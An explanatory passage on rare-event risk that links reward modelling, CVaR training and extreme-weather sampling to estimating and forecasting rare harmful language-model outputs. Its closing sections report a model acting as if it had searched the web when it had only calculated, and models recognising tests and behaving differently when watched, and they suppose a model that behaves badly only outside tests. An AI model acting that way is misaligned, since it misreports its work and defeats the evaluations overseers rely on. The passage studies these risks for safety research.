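Low percentiles depend on the variance, which is hard to learn from raters' choices. Suppose 84% of raters prefer A to B, and the model gives A a mean of 1 and B a mean of 0. The 84% fits equally well whether raters disagree only about B or only about A, with a standard deviation of 1 in either case. A has the higher 1st percentile in the first case (1 versus −2.3), but B has the higher one in the second (0 versus −1.3).

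*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that different combinations of means and variances can imply the same preferences, even after comparisons with other responses narrow the possibilities. It proves that two anchors, used as extra reference points, remove the ambiguity. The resulting reward models did better than the alternatives on four datasets in which raters disagreed.

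A mean and a variance may describe raters' scores poorly. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that the scores often fall into opposed clusters instead of scattering around an average. The paper's reward model can output a distribution with several peaks, and does so more often for responses that strongly divide raters. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers reflect no underlying preference. If so, part of the distribution describes how people respond to being asked, and scoring a response by a low percentile could penalize it for noise.

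### Training on the worst outcomes

Reinforcement learning trains a system, or agent, by rewarding the results of its actions. The usual aim is the highest average return, where the return $R$ is the total reward from one run. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over only the worst share $\alpha$ of runs. An equivalent definition is easier to train on:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_v\left\{v-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\,v-R)\right]\right\}.$$

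Raising $v$ slightly increases the first term by the same amount, while the second term subtracts $P(R<v)/\alpha$ times that amount. The two effects balance when $P(R<v)=\alpha$, so the best $v$ is the return that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs from the rest. An agent can learn this threshold and its behaviour together.

Three invented policies illustrate what an agent gains and loses by training on CVaR.

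| Policy | Average return | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Fast: 10 in 99% of runs, −100 in 1% | 8.9 | −12 |
| Careful: always 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ambitious: 20 in 90% of runs, 7 in 10% | 18.7 | 7 |

CVaR favours the careful policy over the fast one. That choice raises the average return in the worst 5% of runs by 20 and lowers the overall average by only 0.9. But CVaR also favours the careful policy over the ambitious one, even though that choice raises the average in the worst 5% by only 1 and lowers the overall average by 10.7. Developers can limit such excessive caution by training on a mixture of the average return and CVaR.

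CVaR also makes poor use of data. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the worst 5% of runs get 20 times the weight they would in an ordinary average and the rest get none, so only 50 of 1,000 runs are useful. A 1-in-100,000 failure would probably not occur in those 1,000 runs, and CVaR cannot penalize a failure that never occurs in training.

If the rewards already account for the full harm of every failure, the cost-loss rule favours the highest average return and CVaR is unnecessary. CVaR makes more sense when developers doubt that the rewards weight failures correctly, or when recovery from a single failure would be impossible.

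Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by their 1st percentile, which is similar to using CVaR, except that CVaR also depends on how bad the outcomes below the percentile are. Their distribution also describes disagreement among raters, whereas CVaR in reinforcement learning usually describes variation between runs.

### Sampling rare weather

Researchers can make a simulation produce rare events more often and then correct for the increased frequency. One approach divides the event into steps. A one-in-a-million event might consist of six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. Researchers estimate each step's probability from a few thousand runs, start the next step's runs from those that succeeded, and multiply the six probabilities.

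Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, used a related method to study week-long heatwaves in a simplified climate model. They ran 400 simulations at once and stopped at intervals to forecast each one with a fast AI model. They copied the simulations that seemed headed for extreme heat, dropped less likely ones, and adjusted the weights to keep the probabilities correct. The results matched those of 50,000 ordinary simulations for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years. Estimates from 400 ordinary simulations were accurate only for heatwaves as rare as about once in 50 years.

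For heatwaves expected once in 10,000 years, the method generally reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 100, though on one measure for France the factor was only 10 to 25. The AI model was accurate enough to identify which simulations were worth copying, but not to replace the climate model. Running it 50,000 times by itself gave wrong frequencies even for heatwaves expected once a decade.

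Schreck, Chapman and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Tropical Cyclogenesis Rates via Rare-Event Sampling in a Neural Weather Emulator*, divided the growth of Atlantic storms into steps of falling central pressure, from 1000 to 975 hPa. Across 98 starting states from 2022, their method was 3 to 140 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, and the gain was largest when storms were least likely to form. The method needed an AI model with built-in randomness, because a deterministic one would give every step a probability of zero or one.

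### Estimating rare language-model behaviour

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer many times and then a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Testing only the most likely answer hides rare harmful answers much as a deterministic forecast hides rare outcomes, though this parallel is an inference.

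Rare failures matter because AI systems are used so often. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, a service that answers a million queries a day has a 63% chance of giving at least one harmful answer that day.

Importance sampling reduces the number of answers researchers need to estimate how often a model fails. They sample from an altered model that fails more often, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model produces a harmful answer 100 times as often, each occurrence counts as one hundredth. Angell and colleagues used this method to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with ordinary sampling.

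Rarer events have been estimated only in smaller models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often random inputs lead a very small model to choose a particular next token (a word or part of one). The true probabilities, which they measured with more than four billion samples, ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling did best, but extrapolating from the model's internal activity, which requires no example of the rare output, also beat ordinary sampling.

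In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt fixed and estimated the probability of each of more than 300 rare outputs. They adjusted the original model's weights to create an altered model. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, a small older model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

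| Study | System | Rarity tested | Gain over ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancelin and colleagues | Simplified climate model | Up to once in 50,000 years | About 100 times for the rarest heatwaves |
| Schreck and colleagues | AI weather model | Varies with the starting state | 3 to 140 times |
| Angell and colleagues | Safety-trained chat models | About 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times |
| Yang and colleagues | Models with up to 2.6 billion parameters | Down to 1 in a billion | Over 800 times on average for one type of event rarer than 1 in 10 million |

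The two fields share methods as well as a problem. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) explicitly borrow their methods from statistical physics, where the method used by Schreck and colleagues also originated. They used this approach to find out how often a model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. Yang and colleagues report that, in their tests, the approach found no events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

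### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

Wu and Hilton explain why squared error is a poor way to score these estimates. If the true probability is $10^{-100}$ and the estimate is $10^{-10}$, the squared error is practically zero even though the estimate is far too high. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$, they used

$$\frac{p}{q}-\ln\frac{p}{q}-1,$$

which depends only on the ratio. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so this loss punishes false reassurance more than false alarm. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

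*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduces a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Parulekar and Liu used it to compare the earlier methods with a new one that divides the rare event into steps. The new method ranked first or tied for first when the two kinds of error counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method did better because it tends to overestimate. As with HRES and the AI weather models, the ranking depended on how heavily false alarms were penalized.

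### Forecasting failures before release

Developers also need to know how often a model will fail across all the prompts people send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that each prompt in a small test set would produce a harmful response. They then extended the trend in the ten highest probabilities to a much larger number of prompts, using 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. In tests of dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten.

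Across broader tests of the same kind, this method gave an underestimate 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Ordinary prompts were therefore a poor guide to the worst ones. But the test and the simulated deployment used the same kind of prompts, so the results do not cover users who change their approach.

In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared such forecasts with real use. They had a new model write the next response in a representative sample of past ChatGPT conversations, counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and compared the rates with those after release. The usual alternative is to test a model on prompts that caused earlier models to fail, which is a form of outcome selection.

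For misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, forecasts from the representative sample got the direction of change right in 92% of comparable cases, against 54% for forecasts from the selected prompts. This supports the rule about selecting cases, although the link to weather scoring is an inference. The method's advantage over a simpler forecast was less clear. For one model, GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same.

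The simulation also made one large error, on how often a model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences between the simulation and the real service. They add that a failure expected once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

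### Where the comparison with weather fails

The basic training of language models rewards them for giving the next word the right probability, so they produce a distribution and do not understate rare outcomes for the same reason as GraphCast. Wu and Hilton, and Parulekar and Liu, link rare failures to averaging in a different way. Training minimises the average loss over many inputs, so a model can perform well on average and still respond terribly to a few rare ones. A good average score can hide failures on extreme weather in a similar way, but the problem in language models does not involve forecasting a conditional mean.

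Language models are easier to study than the atmosphere in one respect, because a developer who samples from a chatbot is testing the actual system. Lancelin and colleagues estimated how often heatwaves occur in a climate model, but did not test whether the real atmosphere behaves the same way. The chatbot developer is instead uncertain about what people will ask and how to recognise a failure.

An AI system's failures are harder to measure than temperature. Williams and colleagues used another AI model to label misbehaviour. If such a grader wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless responses, and the real failure occurs once in a million responses, there will be about 100 false flags for every true one.

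Weather forecasters can also check their forecasts against new weather every day, whereas severe AI failures are rare. By the earlier calculation for the river, using the CRPS to tell a correct forecast of 1 in 10 million from a forecast of zero would take about 160 million independent conversations. Tail calibration is therefore a practical check for common misbehaviour but not for catastrophes.

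An AI model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, whereas testing a forecast does not affect the weather. In the OpenAI study, a detector built on GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of that model's transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It flagged simulated conversations at a rate much closer to that for real ones. People seeking harmful information can also adapt by rewording a request until it works.

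The hardest case is a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test and badly otherwise. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of a catastrophic action over a range of inputs wide enough to include anything the model might receive in use. To avoid false positives, the definition of catastrophe would have to be so strict that the model could not satisfy it by accident.
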